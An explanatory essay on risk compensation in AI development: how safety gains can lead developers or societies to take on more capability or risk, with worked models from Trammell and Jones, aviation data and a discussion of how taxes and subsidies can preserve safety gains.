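# Risk compensation in AI development: when better safety technology leads to faster or riskier development, and how taxes and subsidies can prevent it

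## What risk compensation is and how it differs from similar effects

Risk compensation is the tendency to take more risk once an activity becomes safer. A driver with better brakes may drive faster. An AI developer with better safeguards may build a stronger system, release it sooner or drop some other precaution. Economists also call this offsetting behaviour, or the Peltzman effect, after Sam Peltzman. In 1975 he claimed that safety rules for American cars had not reduced highway deaths because riskier driving and other responses had offset virtually all of their benefit. The size of that offset is disputed. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some offsetting, but far less than the direct benefit of the safety devices.

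Modeling Cooperation, a group that studies competition between AI developers, asks why a safety breakthrough might not make AI systems less risky. In its hypothetical example, researchers find a way to align many AI systems, meaning to make them act according to their makers' values, with little loss of performance. The researchers share it with every relevant company and government, but several years later the systems that companies deploy are just as risky as before.

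The safety breakthrough may have worked as intended. Any given system is now safer, so a company can move to a more capable and more dangerous one without taking more risk than it accepted before. Competition gives it a reason to do so. Modeling Cooperation based the puzzle on the safety-performance tradeoff model, a model of AI competition by Robert Trager and four colleagues, but adds that worrying amounts of risk compensation can occur even without competition.

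The capability level, C, combines how powerful a developer's AI is and how widely the developer deploys it into a single choice. The safety level, S, is how well developed safety measures are; a higher S makes any given C less dangerous. The survival probability, P, is the probability that no catastrophe happens. Each developer also has a capability limit, which papers on AI races call the performance boundary. This is the highest C it could reach or would want if safety were no concern. A developer's restraint is how far below that limit it stays because it fears catastrophe. A developer with no restraint has nothing to relax when safety improves, so a safety gain lowers risk by its full amount. Modeling Cooperation draws the odd implication that safety work may be most useful when companies care little about safety.

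### The offset ratio

A safety gain changes risk in two ways. The direct effect is the fall in risk that would follow if developers went on behaving as before. The behavioural effect is the rise in risk that follows when they respond by choosing a higher capability level. The offset ratio is the behavioural effect divided by the direct effect:

offset ratio = (final risk − risk at unchanged behaviour) ÷ (original risk − risk at unchanged behaviour)

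A ratio of 0 means the whole safety gain remains, and a ratio of 1 means none of it does. Above 1, the safety measure backfires, meaning the total probability of catastrophe is higher than it would be without the measure.

The hazard is the probability per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. To illustrate the ratio with invented numbers, suppose the yearly hazard equals C/S and a research programme doubles S from 100 to 200.

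| Case | C | S | Yearly hazard | Offset ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the programme | 10 | 100 | 10% | – |
| No response | 10 | 200 | 5% | 0 |
| Partial offset | 14 | 200 | 7% | 0.4 |
| Full offset | 20 | 200 | 10% | 1 |
| Backfire | 26 | 200 | 13% | 1.6 |

The direct effect is a benefit of 5 percentage points in every case. With a partial offset, the developer's response cancels 2 of those points, leaving a net benefit of 3. With a full offset, it cancels all 5, as in the puzzle. In the last row, the response adds 8 points of risk, leaving a net loss of 3.

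Under this formula, a 1 percent rise in S divides the hazard by 1.01, and a 1 percent rise in C multiplies it by 1.01. Total risk therefore rises exactly when a 1 percent rise in S leads the developer to raise C by more than 1 percent. Economists call this percentage response an elasticity, and under this formula it equals the offset ratio. In the table, S rises by 100 percent and C rises by 40, 100 or 160 percent, which gives ratios of 0.4, 1 and 1.6.

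C and S have no natural units, so the formula defines them. Doubling S means making whatever change halves the hazard at a fixed capability level, and doubling C means making whatever change doubles the hazard at a fixed safety level. The rule is only as accurate as the assumption that a safety measure divides the hazard by the same factor at every capability level. A filter that makes today's chatbots safer but does nothing for much stronger systems violates this assumption, so one has to calculate the ratio directly from the risks.

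Hazards also accumulate. At a constant hazard rate of 10 percent a year, the probability of survival is about 90 percent after one year and about 37 percent after ten. Whether the length of exposure matters, as well as the level of danger, depends on the source of the danger. State risk accrues for as long as a technology exists, as with a deployed model that criminals could steal in any year. Step risk accrues with each advance, as when a developer switches on a kind of system that nobody has run before. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) call step risk "transition risk" in *Existential Risk and Growth*.

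Developers can respond to safety progress by changing their speed as well as the level they aim for. Racing means developing at full speed, and pacing means holding development back so that safety can keep up. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model this choice in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Two firms each set a development speed between zero and the maximum, while safety advances at a fixed rate. Danger appears once the more advanced firm moves ahead of safety, and it grows or stays the same as the gap widens. The danger in their model is state risk, so existing systems remain dangerous during a pause until safety catches up with them.

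Closely related work differs in emphasis on how often backfire happens. Modeling Cooperation calls it an edge case that needs restrictive assumptions and is highly unlikely in practice. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) includes it among its main results. The paper models two rival states that can deploy either the most powerful version of a technology or a weaker version that they understand better. Making the powerful version somewhat safer can tempt a cautious state to switch to it, which makes the total risk jump. Past a certain level of safety, further improvements no longer tempt states to switch, so each one lowers risk.

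### Effects that look like risk compensation

Anthropic's 2026 model releases are a clear example of risk compensation in AI. In April, the company gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software infrastructure. It said it hoped to offer models of that class to all users if it could develop safeguards that reliably prevented misuse. In June, it judged the safeguards "robust enough for a general release" and launched Claude Fable 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months earlier, the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient.

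Better safeguards led to wider deployment, which is a higher capability level. The company had announced this condition in advance, so nothing about the change was careless or hidden, and it shows that risk compensation can occur without bad faith. This sequence of events isn't enough to calculate the offset ratio, which would require estimates of the risk under the restricted release, under the public release with the new safeguards, and under the public release without them.

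Crowding out is a different response to the same kind of help, in which a developer cuts its own safety effort because others supply safety. For example, a government institute might publish a free tool for detecting deception in AI models, and a developer might then close the team that was building one. The developer's systems may be no more capable than before, but S rises by less than the tool alone would have raised it. Both effects can occur at once, so someone who funds safety research may see a smaller gain in S than expected and also a higher C.

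Moral hazard means taking more risk because someone else will bear the harm, while the probability of harm from a given act stays the same. Stafford and colleagues distinguish it from risk compensation because in risk compensation the act itself has become less likely to cause harm. An AI example of moral hazard is Illinois Senate Bill 3444, which State Senator Bill Cunningham introduced in February 2026. It would protect the developer of a frontier model from responsibility for "critical harms" that the model causes. According to PPC Land, a trade news site, one condition is that the developer did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly. The bill would weaken one reason for developers to take care by moving part of the loss to the victims, without making any model less likely to cause a disaster.

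OpenAI supports the bill, and a spokesperson said that its approach reduces the risk of serious harm while still letting people use the technology. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who has worked on bills that would increase developers' liability, told Fortune (2026) that the approach was "pretty indefensible", because developers would get near-total protection in return for meeting a very weak requirement. Whether the bill would change developers' conduct is an empirical question. If they did become less careful, the cause would be their legal protection rather than an improvement in safety, so this would not be risk compensation.

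Finally, risk compensation can be confused with the effect of safety research that directly improves capability. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people compare or rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. It makes models better behaved, but also more useful and profitable, which can speed up the whole field. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) calls such side effects "capabilities externalities" and gives truthfulness as another case, since a more truthful model is predictably more capable. It recommends that safety researchers report these side effects alongside their safety results, so readers can judge whether total risk has fallen.

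People disagree about how much training with human feedback accelerated AI. Some of the method's developers think other training techniques would have done nearly as well, while critics give it much of the credit for ChatGPT's success and the investment that followed.

This effect can occur without risk compensation. A developer with no fear of catastrophe would still adopt human feedback, because customers like the result, and its systems would still become more capable. But it would show no risk compensation, because fear of catastrophe was never limiting its choices. For a developer that does worry about catastrophe, the same technique can both make its systems more useful and make it more comfortable releasing them. The safety-performance tradeoff model covers only the second effect, because it assumes that safety improvements don't change the capability limit.

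### Who loses when risk rises

An offset ratio above 1 means that the probability of catastrophe has gone up, but not necessarily that the developer or society is worse off.

Better safety technology cannot make a developer worse off if it has no rivals and judges the risk correctly. The developer could keep its old capability level at lower risk, so it would choose a different level only if it preferred the result. This reasoning does not hold when developers compete. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms competing to build artificial general intelligence and finds that, above a critical market size, they race even though reaching the goal has negative expected value for them.

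Whether society is better off depends on how it weighs a technology's benefits against its harm. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the first prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and fewer people would die in crashes, yet few would prefer that world. More accidents can be acceptable if the technology is valuable enough, but they can also leave society much worse off if the people who choose the risk do not bear most of the harm.

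The backfire row of the table can show both outcomes if its hazards are read as probabilities of catastrophe over a single period. Suppose that, if no catastrophe occurs, the technology is worth 100 to the developer at the old capability level and 110 at the higher one, and that the developer values a catastrophe at zero. Before the research programme, the developer's expected value is 0.90 × 100 = 90. Afterwards, it moves to the higher level because the expected value there is 0.87 × 110 = 95.7, compared with 0.95 × 100 = 95 at the old level.

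Society's expected value also includes the harm that a catastrophe does to everyone else. If that harm is 100, society's expected value rises from 90 − 10 = 80 to 95.7 − 13 = 82.7, so society gains even though catastrophe has become more likely. If the harm is 300, the value falls from 60 to 56.7 and society loses. The break-even point is a harm of 190. For a catastrophe that could kill most people, the harm to outsiders would be far larger than the developer's possible gain, which is why this field focuses so much on the probability of catastrophe.

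Even that probability can leave out part of the loss, because it doesn't measure how severe a failure would be. *AI Safety* (2024), a philosophical argument against some safety measures, gives the example of a climber who is certain to fall eventually. Chalk improves the climber's grip, so the fall comes from a greater height and the outcome is worse, even though the probability of a fall is still 1. The analogy applies to AI only if failure is inevitable and a later failure would involve a more powerful system. Both are strong assumptions, but the distinction between the chance of a failure and its severity doesn't depend on them.

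Governments have two basic instruments, subsidies and corrective taxes. A subsidy is public money that makes an activity cheaper or more plentiful, such as a grant to outside safety researchers or a tax credit for a developer's own safety spending. It raises S. A corrective tax is meant to make a developer take into account the harm its choice imposes on others, and it acts on C. AI researchers also use the term "safety tax" for the performance, time or money that a developer gives up to make a system safe. This is unrelated to either instrument, since no government collects it, and much safety research aims to reduce it.

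In the example with a harm of 300, the subsidy alone lowered society's expected value from 60 to 56.7. Suppose the government also charges the developer, in advance, 300 times the probability of catastrophe. Staying at the old capability level is now worth 95 − 15 = 80 to the developer, and moving up is worth 95.7 − 39 = 56.7. The developer therefore stays, the hazard remains at 5 percent, and society keeps all of the safety gain it paid for.

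## Working out how one developer responds to a safety gain

In *Notes on risk compensation*, the economist Philip Trammell works through the simplest case, a single developer that has no rivals and judges the danger correctly. Safety research done outside the company fixes the safety level S. The developer then chooses its capability level C and deploys a system that either causes a catastrophe at once or turns out to be safe. Whether the developer's response partly offsets the safety gain, fully offsets it or backfires depends on a single number, k.

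### Deriving the developer's choice

The probability of survival is

P = exp(−C/S)

where exp(−x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power −x. Survival is certain when C is 0. It falls to 61 percent when C is half of S, and to 37 percent when C equals S. If C/S is a yearly hazard, as in the earlier example, this is the probability of getting through one year.

If no catastrophe happens, the developer's payoff is C + k. A catastrophe counts as 0, so k is how much better the developer thinks life without the AI is than catastrophe. Having the payoff rise in a straight line with C is mostly a choice of units, because one unit of capability is defined as whatever increase adds one unit to the payoff. The survival formula and the assumption that C can rise without limit are more serious restrictions.

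The developer picks the C that maximises

expected payoff = exp(−C/S) × (C + k)

A small step up in C raises the payoff from survival at a proportional rate of 1/(C + k) and lowers the probability of survival at a proportional rate of 1/S. Going further pays as long as the gain exceeds the loss, so the developer stops where the two are equal:

1/(C + k) = 1/S, which gives C = S − k

If S is smaller than k, even the first step costs more than it brings, and the developer stays at C = 0. Otherwise, putting C = S − k back into the survival formula gives

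P = exp(−(S − k)/S) = exp(−(1 − k/S))

S now appears only in the fraction k/S. Better safety therefore changes the probability of survival only if k is something other than zero, and the sign of k decides the direction. For three illustrative values of k, the formula gives these survival probabilities:

| Safety level S | k = −1 | k = 0 | k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 37% | 100% |
| 2 | 22% | 37% | 61% |
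| 4 | 29% | 37% | 47% |
| 8 | 32% | 37% | 42% |

With k = 0, the developer thinks life without the AI is as bad as catastrophe. It sets C equal to S, so an equal increase in C fully offsets any increase in S, and the chance of survival stays at 37 percent however much safety research anyone does.

When k is above 0, the developer prefers life without the AI to catastrophe. In this case, which Trammell considers more typical, safety research lowers the chance of survival. At k = 1 and S = 1, the technology is so dangerous that the developer leaves it alone, and everyone survives. The developer chooses C = 1 at S = 2 and C = 3 at S = 4, which lowers the chance of survival to 61 percent and then 47 percent. Further safety gains lower it towards a limit of 37 percent.

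With k below 0, the developer would rather suffer the catastrophe than go without the AI. Safety research raises the probability of survival only in this case, and the developer's response still offsets part of the gain. Few people would say they prefer human extinction to going without AI. But the formula applies to any gamble with one fixed bad outcome, and a dying patient might think this way about a dangerous treatment.

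For small changes, the offset ratio is S/(S − k), the percentage by which C rises when S rises by 1 percent. With k = 1, the ratio is 2 at S = 2 and 1.33 at S = 4, so backfire is worst just after the developer has begun to take risks. With k = −1, the ratio is 0.67 at S = 2. For larger changes, the ratio has to be calculated from the risks themselves. If S doubles from 2 to 4 with k = 1, survival would rise from 61 to 78 percent if behaviour stayed the same, but it actually falls to 47 percent, a ratio of about 1.8. If S starts at 1, the ratio is undefined because the developer is taking no risk that the research could remove.

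At any given S, a higher k still raises the chance of survival. At S = 4, survival is 37 percent with k = 0, 61 percent with k = 2 and 78 percent with k = 3. A developer with more to lose holds back more, so it has more restraint to give up when the technology improves.

Economists had found that a safety gain can backfire for a single decision-maker well before anyone applied the idea to AI. Hause (2006), in *Offsetting Behavior and the Benefits of Safety Regulations*, modelled potential accident victims who take less care once a policy protects them, and derived conditions under which their response more than cancels the policy's direct effect. Hause also showed that stronger risk aversion makes the offset larger relative to that effect. Risk aversion is only loosely comparable to k, which measures what the developer has to lose rather than its dislike of gambles, but in both models caution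 makes a larger offset possible.

### Safety research as a cut in the price of capability

The result for positive k seems perverse, since a developer that values survival responds to better safety technology by accepting less safety. Trammell explains it with a shopper who buys carrots and potatoes. The government funds better carrot farming, which raises the yield of a piece of land from 1 carrot to 1.2 and makes carrots cheaper. The shopper will probably buy at least as many carrots as before, but her potato purchases may rise or fall. If she sees the two as interchangeable, she switches to carrots and buys fewer potatoes. If she wants a fixed ratio of the two in her stew, she spends part of the saving on extra potatoes. In an intermediate case, she buys exactly as many potatoes as before.

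A developer gains capability by giving up some probability of survival, and safety research reduces how much it must give up for a given gain. A government that subsidises safety research because it wants more survival is therefore like one that subsidises carrots (capability) because it wants people to eat potatoes (survival).

Some numbers show why k matters. Suppose k = 1 and S doubles from 2 to 4. The developer can choose any survival probability it likes, and each one comes with a certain amount of capability. Three of its options are:

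| Survival probability | C at S = 2 | C at S = 4 | Expected payoff at S = 2 | Expected payoff at S = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | 0.5 | 1 | 1.17 | 1.56 |
| 61% | 1 | 2 | 1.21 | 1.82 |
| 47% | 1.5 | 3 | 1.18 | 1.89 |

Doubling S doubles the capability available at every survival probability. If k were 0, this would also double every expected payoff, so the best option would stay the same and survival would not change. With k = 1, doubling S doubles only part of the payoff. The cautious option gains 33 percent, because much of its value comes from k, which safety research does not increase. The riskiest of the three options gains 60 percent and becomes the best choice.

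This argument doesn't use the exponential formula. It needs only one condition, which is that moving from a safety level S to a higher level S′ lets the developer multiply C by the same factor, m, from any starting level, without changing its chance of survival:

P(C, S) = P(m × C, S′) for every C

The factor m may depend on S and S′ but not on C. In the exponential formula, m is S′/S. If m meets this condition and some finite capability level is best for the developer, k = 0 means a full offset and a positive k means survival falls.

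Trammell gave another formula that satisfies the condition in reply to a reader who was troubled that, under the exponential one, danger begins with the first bit of capability. If survival is 1 − C²/S (and zero once C² exceeds S), the first steps carry almost no risk. With k = 0 the developer maximises

(1 − C²/S) × C = C − C³/S

The slope of this expression is 1 − 3C²/S, which is zero when C²/S is one third. The developer therefore ends with a survival probability of two thirds, whatever the value of S. It chooses C = 1 when S = 3 and C = 2 when S = 12, and the danger is the same in both cases.

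With k = 1 in this formula, backfire returns in a milder form. The developer chooses C = 1 at S = 5 and survives with a probability of 80 percent. At S = 16 it chooses C = 2 and survives with a probability of 75 percent. More than tripling the safety level therefore lowers the survival probability by 5 percentage points, whereas doubling it from 2 to 4 under the exponential formula lowers it by 14. The effect has the same direction under every formula that meets the condition, but its size varies, so these percentages are not forecasts.

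### Safety gains that do not scale

The condition can fail, and then a safety gain may produce no offset. For example, the developer with k = 1 and S = 2 chooses C = 1 and has a 61 percent chance of survival. Suppose researchers find a measure that halves the danger from the first unit of capability but doesn't change the danger that each further unit adds. Going beyond C = 1 is as unattractive as before, so the developer stays there, and its chance of survival rises to 78 percent. If the measure had halved the danger at every level, the chance of survival would have fallen to 47 percent.

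Most real measures probably lie between these extremes. Trammell points out that no safety gain can avoid the problem entirely. Survival is certain at C = 0 with or without the new measure, so the measure can improve the odds of survival only at higher levels of capability. Its benefit must therefore grow with capability over at least part of the range, which gives the developer a reason to increase capability there. But that part of the range may lie below the level the developer has already reached, as in the example.

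The same condition helps explain why Modeling Cooperation calls backfire an edge case. In its model of competing firms, backfire requires a safety improvement that scales to all levels of performance and a particular mathematical rule for deciding who wins the competition. Only the scaling requirement applies to a lone developer, who has no competition to win. A safety improvement may not scale, as the earlier example of a chatbot filter suggests, but safety researchers often aim for methods that keep working as AI becomes more capable. If they succeed, their progress will satisfy the condition.

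### What happens near the capability limit

So far the developer has had no capability limit, which is unrealistic, because larger systems cost more to build and run and at some point the extra benefit stops covering the extra cost. Suppose the limit is 3, with k still equal to 1. The developer follows C = S − k until S reaches 4 and then stays at C = 3:

| Safety level S | Capability chosen | Survival probability | Developer's expected payoff |
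|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 1.21 |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 1.89 |
| 6 | 3 | 61% | 2.43 |
| 8 | 3 | 69% | 2.75 |

Survival now follows a U-shape. It falls until the developer no longer holds back at all, then rises because the developer can't respond to extra safety by holding back even less. It is back to 61 percent at S = 6 and reaches 69 percent at S = 8. It approaches 100 percent as S grows but never again reaches it, as it did at S = 1, when nobody used the technology.

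The size of a research programme therefore matters as well as its quality. Starting from S = 2, a programme that doubles safety lowers survival, one that triples it leaves survival unchanged, and one that quadruples it raises survival by 8 points, with an offset ratio of about 0.7. Someone who evaluated the largest programme halfway through would correctly conclude that it had lowered survival so far.

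With a higher limit, safety must improve more before survival recovers. If the limit is 9 instead of 3, survival keeps falling until S = 10, where it is 41 percent, and returns to 61 percent only at S = 18, a ninefold improvement from S = 2.

The depth of the dip depends on how the limit compares with k. At its lowest, the survival probability is exp(−limit/(limit + k)). If the AI at its best could add only a tenth as much as k, the survival probability would never fall below 91 percent, because a sensible developer would take little risk for so small a gain. The dip is deep only when the technology's possible benefits are large compared with what people already have. Trammell expects risk compensation in AI to become stronger if developers can one day build systems that promise utopia but carry large risks. Whether today's developers hold back at all is a separate empirical question.

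The abrupt stop at C = 3 is artificial, and Trammell calls it suspicious. Making planes 1 percent safer would probably make pilots slightly more careless, though not 1 percent more. In reality, the benefits of capability usually shrink gradually as a developer nears its limit, so safety concerns always hold it back a little and extra safety always lets it go a little further.

An example with diminishing returns shows how much this matters. As before, k = 1 and the payoff reaches 4 at the limit of C = 3, but each step towards the limit now adds less than the one before. The payoff is 4 − (3 − C)²/3, where C measures capability in ordinary units instead of units of payoff. The developer begins to take risks at S = 0.5. Survival falls to a low of 61 percent at S = 2, then recovers to 70 percent at S = 5.5 and 81 percent at S = 11.75. Between S = 5.5 and S = 11.75, the developer still moves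 from C = 2 to C = 2.5, an offset ratio of about 0.24. Compared with the version where the gains stop abruptly, the dip in survival is shallower and ends sooner, and a modest partial offset follows it.

### The aeroplane example

Aviation seems to have gone through both halves of the U. Few people would fly in aircraft as dangerous as the first prototypes, a point that Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, also applies to AI. Deaths rose as aircraft became safe enough for ordinary passengers.

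The deadliest year for airline passengers was 1972, when crashes killed 2,373 people, but flying had already become much safer by then. According to Flight Safety Australia's *The year of flying dangerously*, a passenger boarding an airliner had a 1 in 25,000 chance of being in a fatal crash in 1959 and about a 1 in 500,000 chance by the end of the 1960s. Deaths then fell to 560 in 2015, even though the number of passengers had risen from about 360 million a year to 3.4 billion. *Number of Yearly Fatalities due to Air Transport Crashes, 1918-2021* puts yearly deaths in the 2010s at about the same level as in the 1930s.

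The improvement has continued for decades. MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer* gives the risk as one death per 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 and one per 13.7 million in 2018–2022. In 2025, 394 people died on board 38.7 million flights, according to IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association. That was high by recent standards but still far below 1972.

Deaths per airline passenger fell roughly fortyfold between 1972 and 2015, so if traffic had stayed at its 1972 level, about 60 people would have died in 2015 instead of 560. Even if greater safety had caused all the growth in traffic, the offset ratio would be only about 0.2. The true ratio is probably lower, because cheaper tickets and higher incomes also increased air travel.

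The rise in deaths before 1972 is weaker evidence for the model because part of it reflects larger aircraft. Only 72 airliners crashed in 1972, compared with 99 in 1948, but the later crashes killed many more people. The airline industry also had many separate accidents to learn from. After the 1972 crash of a Lockheed TriStar whose crew were distracted by a faulty light bulb, airlines began to change how pilots divide tasks in the cockpit. A developer that causes an existential catastrophe can't learn from it, so aviation's return to greater safety doesn't show that AI would recover in the same way.

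Trammell attributes the later fall in deaths to aviation being close to its capability limit. An airline that ignored safety could offer only slightly cheaper tickets and save passengers only a few minutes. He contrasts this with heroin, which people use far less than alcohol largely because it is so dangerous. If heroin became as safe as alcohol, he thinks it would probably become more popular than alcohol is now and eventually kill more people than alcohol does. This is a thought experiment, but it shows why it matters how much more of a risky activity people would choose if it were harmless.

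### Why a higher risk can still be worth taking

In the table with the capability limit, the developer's expected payoff rises in every row, including those where survival falls. It rises from 1.00 at S = 1 to 1.89 at S = 4. At S = 4 the developer could still choose C = 0 and receive a payoff of 1 for certain, but it prefers a 47 percent chance of a payoff of 4.

The result does not depend on the survival formula, because a lone developer that understands the risk can always stay at its old capability level. The fall in survival is a reason not to fund the research if the developer ignores part of the harm, or if the funder cares about survival above everything else.

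### What the model leaves out

For a funder, the model's most important omission is time. In the model, the developer responds to safety research immediately and completely. In practice, a company needs months or years to train a stronger system, and until it does, the safety gain lowers risk by its full amount. With k = 1 and S rising from 2 to 4, the probability of survival is 78 percent before the developer responds and 47 percent afterwards. If the developer has already made a choice it cannot reverse, it never responds.

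Lags also make the effect hard to notice. A researcher who sees no acceleration in the month after publishing a safety paper has learned very little about the paper's long-run effect. Trammell expects that risk compensation usually offsets only some of the safety gain, partly because of these delays and partly because people are often close to their capability limit. He takes no position on whether the effect is large or small for AI.

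The model also assumes the developer has no rivals. Competition can raise the reward for a small lead, as in motor racing, where driving slightly faster can decide who wins. The developer does no safety work of its own, so the model also excludes crowding out.

Finally, many AI systems are useful and pose no threat of catastrophe, but in the formula every positive C is dangerous. Trammell therefore defines C = 0 as the highest capability level at which survival is certain, so k includes the value of all harmless AI, and "life without the AI" means life without dangerous AI.

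This works as long as safety research doesn't move the boundary between harmless and dangerous systems. Suppose it does, making the first unit of capability completely safe while the danger from each further unit stays the same. For the developer with k = 1 and S = 2, the harmless option is now worth 2 instead of 1. In effect k has risen to 2, so the best choice is to take no risk, and the chance of survival rises from 61 to 100 percent.

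Specialised systems might have this effect, because if harmless systems could deliver most of what people want from AI, a developer would have little reason to take risks to provide the rest. Carlsmith argues that an AI skilled in one kind of scientific research, but not in hacking, persuasion or military strategy, seems much less dangerous than a general one and about as useful for curing cancer. But he adds that narrow systems can still be very dangerous, since one that is good at science could design a virus, and that general systems have commercial advantages.

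## Working out how far a society goes when each year of AI becomes safer

Trammell's developer takes one gamble and learns the result at once. But a society can choose how many years to use a dangerous technology. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023; published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024) models that decision. In the model, advanced AI raises economic growth to a rate g, and each year of using it carries a probability δ of killing everyone. Society chooses T, the number of years to use it.

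If consumption per person starts at 1, it ends at exp(gT), and the probability of survival is exp(−δT). Jones simplifies by letting all the growth and all the danger arrive at once, after which the survivors keep the higher consumption forever. Society then maximises

expected utility = exp(−δT) × u(c), where c = exp(gT)

Here u(c) is the utility of a year of life at consumption c, and death counts as 0. One more year of AI adds growth worth g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the utility of one extra unit of consumption. It also puts δ × u(c) at stake. Society stops when the gain and the loss are equal:

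v(c) = u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g/δ

The left side, v, is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for the United States today, because a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 and consumption per person is around $40,000. If AI brings 10 percent growth at a 1 percent annual risk, g/δ is 10. Society should then run the AI until people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten years of consumption. If growth is still 10 percent but the annual risk is above 1.67 percent, g/δ is below 6, so society should never start.

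Neither population size nor the rate at which society discounts the future affects this calculation. Future generations share the higher living standards as well as the danger, so giving them more weight doesn't change the choice.

### How total risk responds to a lower annual risk

The answer turns on how quickly life becomes more valuable as people get richer. Under log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. With today's value of life at 6, utility is 6 + ln(c), and v happens to equal utility itself, so the stopping rule becomes 6 + gT = g/δ. Multiplying through by δ/g gives

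cumulative hazard = δT = 1 − (δ × 6)/g

This is Trammell's formula for one developer, where gT is the capability level, g/δ is the safety level and k is 6. Since k is positive, every fall in the annual risk raises the total.

In the other case, utility levels off. Economists use a number called risk aversion to measure how fast extra consumption loses its value, and for log utility that number is 1. When it is 2, utility in Jones's model is 7 − 1/c, which is 6 today and can never exceed 7, however rich people become. The value of life then rises in step with consumption, and society reaches its stopping point much sooner.

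| Annual risk | Years of AI, log utility | Total risk, log utility | Years of AI, risk aversion 2 | Total risk, risk aversion 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 1% | 40 | 33% | 4.5 | 4.4% |
| 0.5% | 140 | 50% | 11 | 5.3% |
| 0.1% | 940 | 61% | 27 | 2.6% |

The first two rows match Jones's published results, which round 4.4 percent to 4. The last two rows are not in the paper and come from putting lower annual risks into the same formulas.

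Under log utility, halving the annual risk from 1 percent leads society to run AI for 140 years instead of 40. If it still stopped after 40 years, the total risk would fall to 18 percent, so the offset ratio is about 2.2. Further safety gains keep raising the total risk, towards a limit of 63 percent. These numbers are hard to believe, though. Consumption after 40 years would be 55 times today's, which Jones compares with an 18-fold rise in American income per person since 1870. After 140 years it would be 1.2 million times today's, and under log utility the next doubling would still be worth as much as the first.

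With risk aversion of 2, halving the annual risk from 1 percent to 0.5 percent also backfires, with an offset ratio of 1.4, but total risk rises by less than one percentage point. Cutting the annual risk further, to 0.1 percent, lowers total risk. In both steps society runs AI for about 2.4 times as long as before, and total risk falls only when the annual risk drops by a larger factor than that. It drops by a factor of 2 in the first step and 5 in the second. Over the full drop from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, the offset ratio is 0.55.

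Survival follows a U-shape, as it did for a single developer with a capability limit, but here the cause is that the technology's benefits run out. As the annual risk falls from 1 percent, total risk rises from 4.4 percent to a peak of about 5.4 percent, when the annual risk is near 0.6 percent. It returns to 4.4 percent only once the annual risk has fallen to 0.26 percent, so a safety programme that starts from 1 percent has to make each year almost four times safer before it lowers total risk. At an annual risk of 2 percent, society doesn't use the AI at all, so total risk is zero and a safety programme that starts there can't lower it.

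Most economists' estimates put risk aversion between these two cases. With risk aversion of 1.5, the same formula gives a total risk of 7.8 percent when the annual risk is 1 percent, and 9.6 percent and 5.0 percent for the two lower annual risks. Total risk still rises and then falls as annual risk drops, but the peak is higher and the fall after it is larger.

Judged by its own preferences, society is better off each time AI becomes safer. With risk aversion of 2, expected utility is 6 without AI and rises to 6.08, 6.31 and 6.75 as the annual risk falls to 1, 0.5 and 0.1 percent. But under this valuation, a 10 percent chance that everyone dies is only as bad as the certain death of 10 percent of people. Jones points out that many people consider the chance of extinction worse, and a society that shared their view would stop earlier.

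### One-time risks and longer lives

Jones's second model replaces the annual risk with a single gamble at the moment society adopts the technology. It also gives society something to lose by gambling, since consumption grows by 2 percent a year without AI. The output is a cutoff, the highest one-time extinction risk worth accepting:

| What AI brings if it goes well | Cutoff, near-log utility | Cutoff, risk aversion 2 |
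|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% |
| Unlimited consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 57% | 29% |

Because society adopts the AI only when the one-time risk is below a cutoff, its response to safety research can be abrupt. With the 4.9 percent cutoff, a measure that lowers the one-time risk from 6 to 4 percent leads society to adopt the AI, so the risk it actually runs rises from zero to 4 percent. A second measure that lowers the risk from 4 to 2 percent doesn't change the decision, so the risk society runs falls by the full 2 percentage points.

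With risk aversion of 2, longer lives raise the cutoff for acceptable extinction risk far more than greater wealth does, but with near-log utility, wealth raises it more. When risk aversion is 2, utility has a ceiling, which limits the benefit of even unlimited consumption. A lower death rate and a lower extinction risk both mean more years of life, so they trade off directly. A society that expects AI to cure cancer and heart disease may accept a 29 percent risk that it would otherwise refuse. Safety gains that reduce a very dangerous technology's risk to 25 percent could then lead that society to adopt it.

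Caring more about the future can raise or lower the risk a society accepts. When Jones lowers the discount rate, the cutoff for unlimited consumption falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent at risk aversion of 2. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the cutoff from 30 to 91 percent, because many future generations would live longer.

Both models take the level of risk as given, so society can't spend money to reduce it or wait for researchers to do so. Jones acknowledges this omission and later addresses it in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025). Both models also assume that a society that never uses the AI faces no danger of extinction.

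### When going faster lowers the total risk

Trammell and Aschenbrenner reject that last assumption. In the December 2025 version of their paper, they argue that if any risky technology already exists, stopping growth is dangerous too, and that the growth rate that minimizes cumulative risk is typically above zero and may be high. If they are right, a safety measure that makes developers move faster does not necessarily reduce safety.

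The reasoning is simplest for state risk, which builds up for as long as a technology exists. The cumulative hazard from a stage of technology is its yearly hazard multiplied by the years spent there. If the yearly hazard is 1 percent, a society that spends 50 years at that stage faces a 39 percent chance of catastrophe, while one that spends 25 years there faces a 22 percent chance. If a society stays there permanently, the chance approaches 100 percent.

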